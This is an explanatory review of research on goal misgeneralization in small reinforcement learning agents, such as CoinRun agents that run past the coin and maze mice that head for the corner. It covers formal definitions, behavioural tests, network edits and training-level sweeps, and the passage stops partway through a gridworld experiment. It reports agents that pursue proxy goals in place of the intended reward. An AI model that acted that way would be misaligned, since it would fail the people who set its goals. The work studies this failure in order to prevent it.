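# Which environment features shape the proxy goals learned by small reinforcement learning agents

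## Reinforcement learning, generated levels and proxy goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to earn numerical rewards. The designer chooses the reward to encourage a particular goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. An agent can still collect nearly all the available reward in training while pursuing a different goal, if both goals require nearly the same behaviour in the training mazes. For example, when the cheese is always in the top right corner, going to the corner earns as much reward as going to the cheese. Researchers call this substitute goal a proxy goal. If the cheese is later placed elsewhere and the agent still heads efficiently for the corner, they call the failure goal misgeneralization.

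Much of the experimental work on this failure uses small neural networks in computer-generated mazes and platform games. In these simple environments, an experimenter can control the position of the goal, the layout of the walls and the number of different mazes the agent encounters, and then observe which goal the agent learns.

### How an agent learns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes a loop in which, at every time step, the agent observes its state and picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. In a maze, the state is the arrangement of walls, goal and agent, and the actions are steps in four directions. An episode is one run, which ends when the agent reaches the goal, dies or runs out of time. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action for each observation.

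Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.999, a common choice in these experiments, a reward of 10 adds about 9.05 to the return if it arrives after 100 steps and about 6.06 if it arrives after 500. Delay therefore reduces the return, so in a maze with a single reward the best policy takes a shortest route to it.

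A neural network computes the policy using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy for a while, estimate which actions turned out better than expected, and shift the parameters to make those actions more probable. The parameters move along the average of A × ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and A, the advantage, measures how much better than expected the action was. When A is negative, the parameters shift to make the action less probable.

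To judge whether an action did better than expected, training uses a second learned function, called the critic, which estimates the return still to come from a given state. The policy is called the actor. The two often share most of one network and differ only in their final layers. The critic influences the actor during training but does not choose actions, so the two can end up favouring different outcomes.

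Most of the agents discussed here learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy over several passes through it. It removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20 percent, from its old value, which keeps any one batch from changing the policy drastically.

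Many of these agents receive the game as an image, which a convolutional network processes. The network slides small filters, which are grids of learned weights, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches. Later layers combine these records into larger patterns and finally into action probabilities. Because the same filter passes over every position, the network can in principle detect a coin wherever it appears, but training does not necessarily tie the agent's actions to the coin.

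### Generated levels

A level is one instance of an environment, such as a maze with its walls, start position and goal position. Procedural generation means producing levels with an algorithm that makes random choices, and the level distribution gives the probability that the generator produces each possible level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) first defines levels without any reward, then treats a goal as a reward function over them. The same mazes can therefore be paired with two goals, one that the designer rewards and another that happens to match it on those mazes.

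*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) introduced Procgen, the standard collection of generated games. In each of its 16 games, the agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions. Three of the games recur in work on proxy goals. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the far left and must dodge saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. In Maze, a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese in mazes from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25. Heist is a maze with coloured locks and keys, and a gem behind the locks.

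Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen to test whether agents learn a skill or largely memorize solutions, as they do when there are few training levels. Their usual protocol trains an agent on 500 levels and tests it on unseen levels from the same generator. In standard CoinRun, the generator puts the coin at the right-hand end of every level, so the test cannot distinguish an agent that has learned to pursue the coin from one that has simply learned to run right.

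Telling the two apart requires test levels from a different distribution, in which something that was constant in training varies. The agents normally face these levels "zero-shot", meaning without further training.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and gave the first empirical demonstrations of the failure. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, by default with 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, they moved it to a random place that the agent could still reach.

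The agent still cleared obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This result held across several training runs with different random seeds. The failure depends on the coin's fixed position in training, since it becomes rarer when some training levels have randomly placed coins.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a different training algorithm (V-MPO) and a network with memory. They trained ten agents from different seeds and scored each over 1,000 episodes. These agents also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. They earned almost the same reward when the team made the coin invisible, so they had mostly been collecting coins by accident.

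Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, and their result was slightly less clear-cut. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have. The coin may therefore have influenced the agent, but far too weakly to show that the agent was pursuing it.

The agent's goal could instead have been "move right" or "go to the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues point out that "go to the tall wall" would fit as well, so choosing among these takes further tests.

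### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbours

The true goal is what the agent is rewarded for in training, here collecting the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that requires nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training but different behaviour in some other levels. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new levels but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal. A goal in this sense is a description that fits what the agent does. Shah and colleagues stress that their definition does not require the network to represent a goal or the agent to desire it.

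Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, using two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the record of one episode. P(τ | agent) is the probability that something pursuing a goal would produce τ, averaged over many possible reward functions. P(τ | device) is the probability that a policy without a goal would produce τ, averaged over many such policies. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new levels is low and P(τ | agent) exceeds P(τ | device) on average over its trajectories.

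*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this definition sets no threshold for "low". The missing threshold matters little in CoinRun, because the reward for an episode is either 10 or 0, and results with an invisible coin show roughly how much reward an agent indifferent to the coin would get. It would matter more for a mouse that takes the cheese when the cheese is nearby and otherwise heads for the corner.

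Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new levels, by which they mean that a little extra training would quickly get it to do the task well. Under their definition, an agent that still could not reach a coin in the middle of a level after such training would show a failure of capability, whatever else it was doing.

By contrast, an agent that simply loses competence in CoinRun dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the partner and accumulated negative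 rewards, scoring lower than if it had done nothing.

A badly written reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization, though both can lead an agent to do something nobody wanted. The reward in CoinRun is sound. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which uses the same example, notes that the agent receives the reward if and only if it collects the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how well the agent scores on the reward as written. Under a flawed reward, the agent behaves in an unintended way and scores highly, whereas under goal misgeneralization it scores poorly, as the CoinRun agent does when it runs past the coin and gets nothing. A system can have both problems at once.

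### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues state two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralization can arise.

1. The training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills. Otherwise the agent tends to memorize action sequences that break down in new levels, and there is no competence left to misdirect.
2. Some proxy must correlate with the reward in training and then come apart from it in the new levels. The policy earned high reward in training, so whatever it appears to pursue must have gone along with reward there.

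An agent can learn a proxy goal even when the proxy correlates imperfectly with reward. In a variant of Heist called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. The training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent did well by collecting them. The test levels held twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour could only lower its discounted return.

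The two conditions do not guarantee the failure, even together. Both hold in CoinRun regardless of what the agent learns. When the coin is always at the right end, a policy that tracks the coin and a policy that runs right earn practically the same return, so the reward provides almost no basis for training to favor either one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a more recent formal treatment, also concludes only that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals *may* produce goal misgeneralization.

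When several goals fit the training data equally well, the one an agent learns can depend partly on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters. The consistency across seeds suggests that chance played a small role in CoinRun. The rest is inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to settle on some of these solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents adopt to be easier to learn than the true goal, because they rest on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback. They concede that their two conditions are weak, since almost any realistic task meets them. The conditions are enough to show where the failure is possible, but not which goal an agent will learn.

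The design of the levels could plausibly tip the balance in two ways, by changing how much reward a proxy forfeits in training and by changing how easy each goal is to learn. Experimenters now set such features on purpose. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, put the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of training episodes and anywhere at random in the rest. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek one coloured shape and then, in many cases, another. Six features are candidates, and researchers have studied them very unevenly:

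- the share of distinguishing levels (α), meaning training levels in which some best way of pursuing the proxy scores badly on the true goal;
- the goal region, the part of the level in which the goal may appear during training;
- the level-set size, the number of different levels the agent trains on;
- layout openness, or how few walls and dead ends a level has, and so how many routes join two cells;
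- the goal's appearance, such as its colour and shape;
- the order of training, when an agent learns to pursue more than one goal in turn.

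## How to tell which goal an agent is pursuing

The statement that an agent has learned the proxy "go to the corner" can be a claim about behaviour, meaning that the corner predicts the agent's route in new mazes better than the cheese does. It can also mean that some part of the agent's network responds to the corner and that altering this part alters the route. A more demanding reading is that the network stores the corner as an objective, separately from its information about the maze, and selects actions because they serve that objective. Experimenters test the behavioural claim by changing the levels. They test claims about the network by measuring and editing its activations, which are the numbers its units output while it processes an image.

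### Agents and devices

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares P(τ | agent) with P(τ | device), a method that Langosco and colleagues took from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. A device follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, whereas the description of an agent names the function it optimizes. In full, the two probabilities are:

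P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) × η(R), summed over reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) × η(d), summed over fixed policies d

Here η is the prior, the weight that each reward function or policy carries before any observation. If agent and device start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / [P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device)].

The same quantities also rank the candidate goals, since P(R | τ) is proportional to P(τ | R) × η(R).

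Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation in a 20 × 20 gridworld, with scripted trajectories instead of a trained network. Every accessible square was a possible goal with equal prior weight. Given a goal, the agent model takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. In the device model, the step depends on the type of cell ahead. In the results below, a smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation.

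| Scripted trajectory | −log P as agent | −log P as device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position; takes a shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; steps at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; takes a shortest path to it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

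For the trajectory that goes to the old position, the gap of 15.9 makes the agent description about eight million times as probable as the device description. The incompetent trajectory is improbable under both descriptions, slightly more so under the agent description. The misgeneralizing and robust trajectories both get 0.9999, so this number doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. Low reward rules out the true goal, but identifying the alternative requires the ranking of reward functions.

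The table shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly when the candidate goals are squares on a small grid. When behaviour is less clear, the answer depends heavily on the priors. In an example from Orseau and colleagues, an object heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. If the agent model allows occasional changes of goal, its negative log probability is 30.3, against 64.5 for the device model, and the lower figure is favoured. Without such changes, the agent model's figure rises to 92.1, so the formula favours the device. A mouse that sets off for the corner and then turns aside for nearby cheese would raise the same difficulty.

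The result also depends on which devices are considered. For an object that follows walls, a rule for turning whenever a wall is ahead explains the path far better than a goal of avoiding walls does (20.1 against 45.6). Similarly, "run right and jump over obstacles" could count as a device if the set of devices included rules that complex. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and treat the result as a probability relative to an observer's background knowledge.

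Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation becomes intractable in large environments. One way to estimate P(τ | R), the probability of a trajectory given a reward function, is to train an agent on every candidate reward and record its behavior, but this is infeasible for a game played from pixels. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds.

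Later definitions avoid some of these problems and change what counts as a "goal". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) tests one candidate utility function at a time, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. For each attainable level of expected utility, it finds the most random policies that reach that level, then measures how well the best predictor among all these policies predicts the observed policy. A mouse that avoids cheese flawlessly can score as high as one that seeks it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) reserves the word "agent" for systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different consequences. A trained policy with frozen weights generally doesn't meet that condition, but the training process that produced it does.

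### Tests in altered levels

In the games themselves, experimenters use simpler comparisons. The most basic is to move the goal, as in the CoinRun test. Langosco and colleagues got the same result in Maze, where a mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went there when they placed the cheese at random. This is evidence that the agent isn't pursuing the true goal, but it doesn't distinguish between proxies that would produce the same route.

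Separating the remaining proxies requires levels where they would lead to different behavior. For CoinRun, the team built an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right after passing through it. An agent with the goal "go to the wall" would stop there or come back, so "move right" fits better, even though the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall.

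A raw count of coins collected includes those the agent touched by accident, so Langosco and colleagues used the invisible coin as a baseline. Suppose an agent collects the coin in 45 percent of test levels and would touch an invisible one in 40 percent. Only the extra 5 percentage points are evidence that the coin affected its route. The baseline does not explain why an agent misses the coin. The agent may fail to recognize a coin away from its usual wall, or may recognize it but have no tendency to approach it, and the two would look alike.

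The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent is pursuing a proxy goal when it scores low because it is lost. Abdel Sadek and colleagues guard against this by also scoring each policy on the proxy goal, which they never use in training, and on levels where the proxy and the true goal agree. In Keys and Chests, where they found a proxy goal difficult to define, they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The levels that distinguish the two goals have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has collected some it cannot use. The number of keys rose where the true return fell, which suggests that the mouse could still navigate and was using that skill to collect keys.

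Another test is to make the agent choose between two candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The yellow line had been placed at random during training, so position could not explain the preference. The choice is informative only if the agent can reach both objects, so *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots preference against capability for 100 agents in small mazes without dead ends.

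An agent's choice is better evidence of its goal when the choice reduces its return. If an object lies off the shortest route to the reward, an agent indifferent to the object has no reason to leave that route. Lengthening the detour shows how much return an agent will give up to reach the object. The Keys and Chests agent of Langosco and colleagues gives up return to collect surplus keys. The goal of opening as many chests as possible cannot explain why it occasionally spends the rest of an episode trying to collect the key icons in the top right corner of the screen, which only display its inventory.

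Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, added a control to this kind of test. Their agent was a large language model, but the design also applies to small networks. In one set of grids, a key opened nothing, yet the agent picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal steps led towards the key. In another set, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent took the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent in identical grids without the key. The grids without the key serve as a control because an agent might favour one route for unrelated reasons, such as a habit of going up before going right.

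All these tests compare only goals that an experimenter thought to list. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the same mouse and cheese to ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or the end of hunger, and whether it would accept the cheese's protein alone. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that measuring it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive a narrower, mathematical limit. They bound how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even when the agent is guided by a model of its world.

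In maze experiments, these arguments affect how a result should be worded more than the result itself. Experimenters can observe whether the mouse goes to the corner or to the cheese. The label "corner-seeking" is justified for levels like those in the test, but it may fail in a maze whose corner is not at the corner of the screen. A single label may also be too coarse. Brown and Young propose describing an agent's goals by a few underlying variables that change over training.

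### Inside one maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese appeared at random within the 5 × 5 block of cells at the top right, but in the new mazes it could be anywhere. There, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went towards the top-right corner, and sometimes reached neither.

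Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the network would go to the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4 percent of the time. Mini and colleagues infer that the network pursues several goals depending on context.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its output has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. They visually identified eleven channels whose positive activations appeared at the cheese's location and moved when the cheese moved.

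This correlation does not show that the rest of the network uses the information, so the researchers swapped activations between mazes. In 200 mazes, they replaced the eleven channels' activations with values recorded in a different maze, then checked the most probable action at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That action changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour largely through the cheese's position, but they also carry other information.

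A second measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over all open squares in 30 mazes, swapping the eleven cheese-tracking channels changed action probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese positions differed and by 0.88 percent when they matched. Swapping eleven randomly selected channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Only the cheese-tracking channels showed the expected larger effect when the cheese positions differed, but even when the positions matched, swapping these channels changed the policy more than swapping random ones. Averaging over all squares may dilute the effect, because the few decisive junctions count no more than corridor squares.

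The most direct test was to write a false position into the network. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they took the shortest path from the start to a target square, multiplied the probabilities of the steps along it, and took the root that corrects for its length:

normalized path probability = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

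In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average probability of 0.647 per correct step, taken over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without error only about 1.3 percent of the time. The edits did raise the probability of reaching targets at every distance from the usual route to the corner, although distant targets remained harder to reach. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than the edits, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese.

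The team also edited the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, subtracted those for the same maze without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector throughout a run made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares, but adding it did not make the mouse much more likely to do so. To find a similar vector for the top-right corner, they compared activations for a maze with those for a version whose open path extended further into the top right. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less drawn there.

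A follow-up analysis of the same network examined the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the choice of action. It compared two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The total activation of channel 121 was high when the path led up, and another channel behaved almost identically when it led right. When the cheese was in the training region, a total above 30 in channel 121 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. This relationship did not hold when the cheese was elsewhere. In a set of mazes where the channel was strongly active, the mouse still went up 95 percent of the time and usually failed to find the cheese.

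In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, altering channel 121 raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 percent. This supports the idea that the failure comes partly from channels that push for a direction and whose activity was a reliable guide only in training. In the proposed mechanism, many such channels push for different actions, some leading to the cheese and some to the corner, and later layers add up the pushes. The mouse still failed in 48 percent of the mazes after the edit, which fits a mechanism spread over many channels. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar mazes should be given somewhat less weight, because the cheese also tended to be closer to the decision square in the familiar ones.

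### Location or motivation

One objection to the retargeting experiments is that channel 55 could simply register where the cheese is. A false value there would then mislead the mouse about the cheese's location without changing its goal.

Several results fit this reading. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the image. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two cells of its original position, as expected if the vector signals cheese at a particular location. A perceptual signal would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network had already registered the cheese and a stronger signal gave it no new information. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different routes.

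One reply is that any motivation in a network must be made of simple computations that are not themselves motivations. On this view, a circuit that draws the mouse to wherever the cheese is marked is the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, and the marker is part of that motivation. *High-level interpretability*, an essay on detecting objectives inside networks, similarly argues that an internal objective must contain information about its target. For the maze network, that information would include the cheese's current position.

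That reply shows that location signals are compatible with an internal goal, but they are equally compatible with having none. The distinction would matter for an edit that changed whether the mouse went to the cheese without changing the cheese's registered position. The top-right vector comes closest to such an edit. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. However, they computed it from two mazes with different walls, so it may instead encode that a path to the far corner is open.

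The network's choice of route depends on more than a record of the cheese's position, since the mouse ignored some edited locations just as it ignored real cheese in some mazes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) reports a pull towards the top right in a maze network even without an explicit goal. Some later computation must determine whether the mouse heads for the cheese or the corner, and channel 121 is part of that stage. The channel encodes a direction to move in, so it does not map the maze or clearly show which goal the mouse is pursuing.

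Arghal and colleagues tried another way to separate belief from goal. They trained a small network to read their language model's internal map of the grid from its activations, then checked whether each action made sense on that map. On average, 82.5 percent of all actions did, as did 57.9 percent of the actions that were wrong on the real grid. An agent can therefore appear to pursue the wrong goal because it has the wrong map. However, the reconstructed maps were rough, and the actions fitted the real grids slightly better than they fitted the maps. Editing single layers at the places the maps were read from also did not change the agent's actions. Researchers can extract information from a network that the network does not act on, so the successful edits to the maze network are stronger evidence than the pictures of its channels.

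Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be found inside networks, since different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the raw weights could not identify which task each network had learned. This gives reason not to expect a common signature of "cheese-seeking" across networks, but it does not undermine the evidence from an edit that changes one particular mouse's route.

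### What it means to "internalize" a proxy

The CoinRun and Maze agents internalized a proxy in the behavioural sense. In unfamiliar levels, the CoinRun agents still tended to run right and the Maze agents to head for the corner, and they usually did this instead of pursuing the true goal, even when it was in plain view.

There is stronger causal evidence that the network internally represents the cheese as a goal than that it represents the corner as one. The eleven channels track the cheese, which is the true goal, and altering them changes where the mouse goes. The main evidence for the corner is a vector that strengthened the mouse's tendency to go there when added but did not weaken it when subtracted. The analysis of channel 121 shows how a direction learned in training can send the mouse the wrong way, but it does not isolate a representation of the corner as a destination.

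No experiment has shown that these networks hold a separate objective and plan towards it. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate learned optimization inside the agent. The edits to the cheese channels and to channel 121 were made in a single network with a single goal region, so they cannot show whether different training levels would have produced different internal goals. Evidence that level statistics influence what an agent learns to pursue therefore has to come from how agents behave in levels where the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

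## How often training levels separate the goal from its proxy

Training can favour a mouse that seeks the cheese over one that seeks the corner only if it includes levels where heading for the corner earns less reward. Experimenters can easily control the share of such levels, α, and two teams have trained series of agents that differed in little besides α.

### Which levels count as distinguishing

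Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the exact definition. Let V(π) be the expected return that a policy π earns from the true goal in a given level, and let max V be the most that any policy could earn there. They then consider only the policies that pursue the proxy goal as well as possible.

- The level is non-distinguishing if V(π) = max V for every one of these policies.
- The level is C-distinguishing if V(π) < max V − C for at least one of them, where C is a constant of zero or more.

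Every level belongs to exactly one class when C = 0, but with a larger C a level can belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy there loses some true reward but never more than C. The definition covers only the true reward lost by pursuing the proxy, which training can penalize, and not the proxy reward that would be lost by pursuing the true goal.

Cheese in the Corner, the simplest of the team's three test environments, has both distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. A mouse in a 13 × 13 maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the episode ends then or after 128 steps. The proxy goal would instead give a reward of 1 for first reaching the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest routes to the corner and to the cheese are the same, so the level is non-distinguishing.

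If the cheese is ten steps from the mouse and away from the corner, walking straight to it earns 0.999⁹, or about 0.991. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there until time runs out pursues the proxy perfectly and earns nothing, so the level is distinguishing for any C below 0.991. But a mouse that touches the corner and then fetches the cheese also pursues the proxy perfectly, because the proxy rewards only the first visit. If it reaches the cheese at step 50, it earns about 0.952, only 0.039 less than by the direct route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. In this level, staying in the corner loses about 25 times as much reward as passing through it.

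Walls create borderline cases. If the cheese is away from the corner but walled off from the mouse, every policy earns zero reward under the true goal, so all policies are optimal and the level is non-distinguishing. If the only path to the corner goes through the cheese, the mouse can never reach the corner, because taking the cheese ends the episode. All policies are then optimal under the proxy goal, including standing still, which never gets the cheese, so the level is distinguishing.

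The experiments count a level as distinguishing whenever the cheese is outside the corner, even if walls cut the cheese off from the mouse. This happens in about 7 percent of levels with randomly placed cheese and about 18 percent of levels with cheese in the corner, where fewer walls are enough to block it. The resulting error is small, since a nominal α of 10 percent becomes about 11 percent when counting only levels in which the mouse can reach the cheese.

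### Why rare levels may not be enough

Training finds a good policy but not the very best one, so in Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training may end with any policy whose average return on the training levels is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy optimally in every deployment level, and its true return across those levels is more than βC below the best possible.

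The proof constructs such a policy. In each non-distinguishing level, the policy pursues the proxy optimally, which by definition earns the best true return as well. In each distinguishing level, it follows one of the proxy-optimal courses that lose more than C. It can't lose more than 1 in any level, so

training loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

deployment loss > (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC.

For example, let α be 0.5 percent and ε be 0.01 on the return scale. Suppose a perfect policy averages 0.95 in both kinds of level, while a pure corner-seeker averages 0.95 when the cheese is in the corner and 0 when it is elsewhere. In training, the corner-seeker averages 0.995 × 0.95, or about 0.945, which is less than 0.005 below the best and about half of what the tolerance allows. If every deployment level is distinguishing (β = 1), the same policy earns 0.

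The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the tolerance. Policies that go for the cheese are also within the tolerance, and the proof does not show which kind training will find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they show only what is possible and do not model inductive bias, which would have to determine the outcome.

It also follows that rare distinguishing levels are a problem only because training is imperfect. If training were perfect (ε = 0), any positive share of distinguishing levels would rule out a policy that gives up reward in them. If there were no such levels (α = 0), even perfect training could not rule out the corner-seeker, because its training return would be optimal.

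However, a share above ε doesn't guarantee safety. The proof assumes that the proxy-seeker loses everything in each distinguishing level. If it loses a smaller amount L on average, its training loss is α × L, so the size of the loss in these levels matters as much as how common they are. At α = 2 percent and L = 0.4, the training loss is 0.008, which is still within a tolerance of 0.01.

Experimenters do not set ε, and neither team measured it, so the theorem cannot predict the share at which a real agent will switch goals, but it suggests that more thorough training should lower that share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the possibility disappears if an ideal adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest, but the sweeps below use fixed level distributions.

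### Random coins in CoinRun

The first sweep appeared in Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper that introduced the CoinRun failure. The team trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of levels and at the right-hand end in the rest, then tested them on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. In the published version, by Langosco and colleagues, the horizontal axis of the plot extends to 20 percent.

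Goal failures, in which the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level, were counted separately from cases where it dies or gets stuck. The main finding is that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels (about 2,000 of the default 100,000) "greatly improved" the agent's pursuit of the coin, and that more such levels helped further.

The size of the improvement is known only roughly. In a comment under jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the team's online account of the work, a reader called adamShimi took the graph to mean that 2 percent random coins cut the rate of goal failures to a third but did not eliminate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the stronger claim that this share "prevents" goal misgeneralization. They also write that the CoinRun team did not try smaller shares, although the 2021 version includes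 1 percent.

The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. Some of the fall in goal failures could therefore be due to more deaths, because an agent that dies halfway through a level cannot run past the coin. adamShimi guessed that an agent might learn from a few random coins that running right is not enough before it is competent to do anything else. The published version measures deaths on the training levels and goal failures on the test levels, which separates the two rates but does not test the guess.

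*CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the basic experiment with the same number of levels and training steps, allows a rough estimate of how much reward an agent could lose by ignoring the random coins. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end collected it in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels with moved coins. A blind baseline that cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 percent, so running right picks up more than half of the random coins by accident.

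If an agent misses about 41 percent of randomly placed coins, and 2 percent of training levels have one, it loses about 0.8 percent of the available reward by ignoring the coin. The actual loss may be smaller, since some of those misses may be deaths. If the original agents behaved similarly, a loss of less than 1 percent of the reward was enough to change what most of them pursued. This estimate combines results from two separate experiments, and neither team made it.

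Shah and colleagues also got agents to follow the coin anywhere in the level, by varying its position within the last fifth of every training level. Their result supports the general point that varied coin positions help, but they moved nearly every coin a short way rather than a few coins a long way.

### Three gridworlds under domain randomization

The 2 percent figure comes from a single game and may not be typical. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a much wider sweep in three small grid environments modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues. Each uses a 13 × 13 maze in which each cell has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. The agent's input is a stack of grids, or channels, rather than a picture, with zeros and ones marking where the walls, the mouse and the objects are. In Cheese on a Dish, the maze contains both cheese and a dish, only the cheese earns reward, and reaching either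 object ends the episode.

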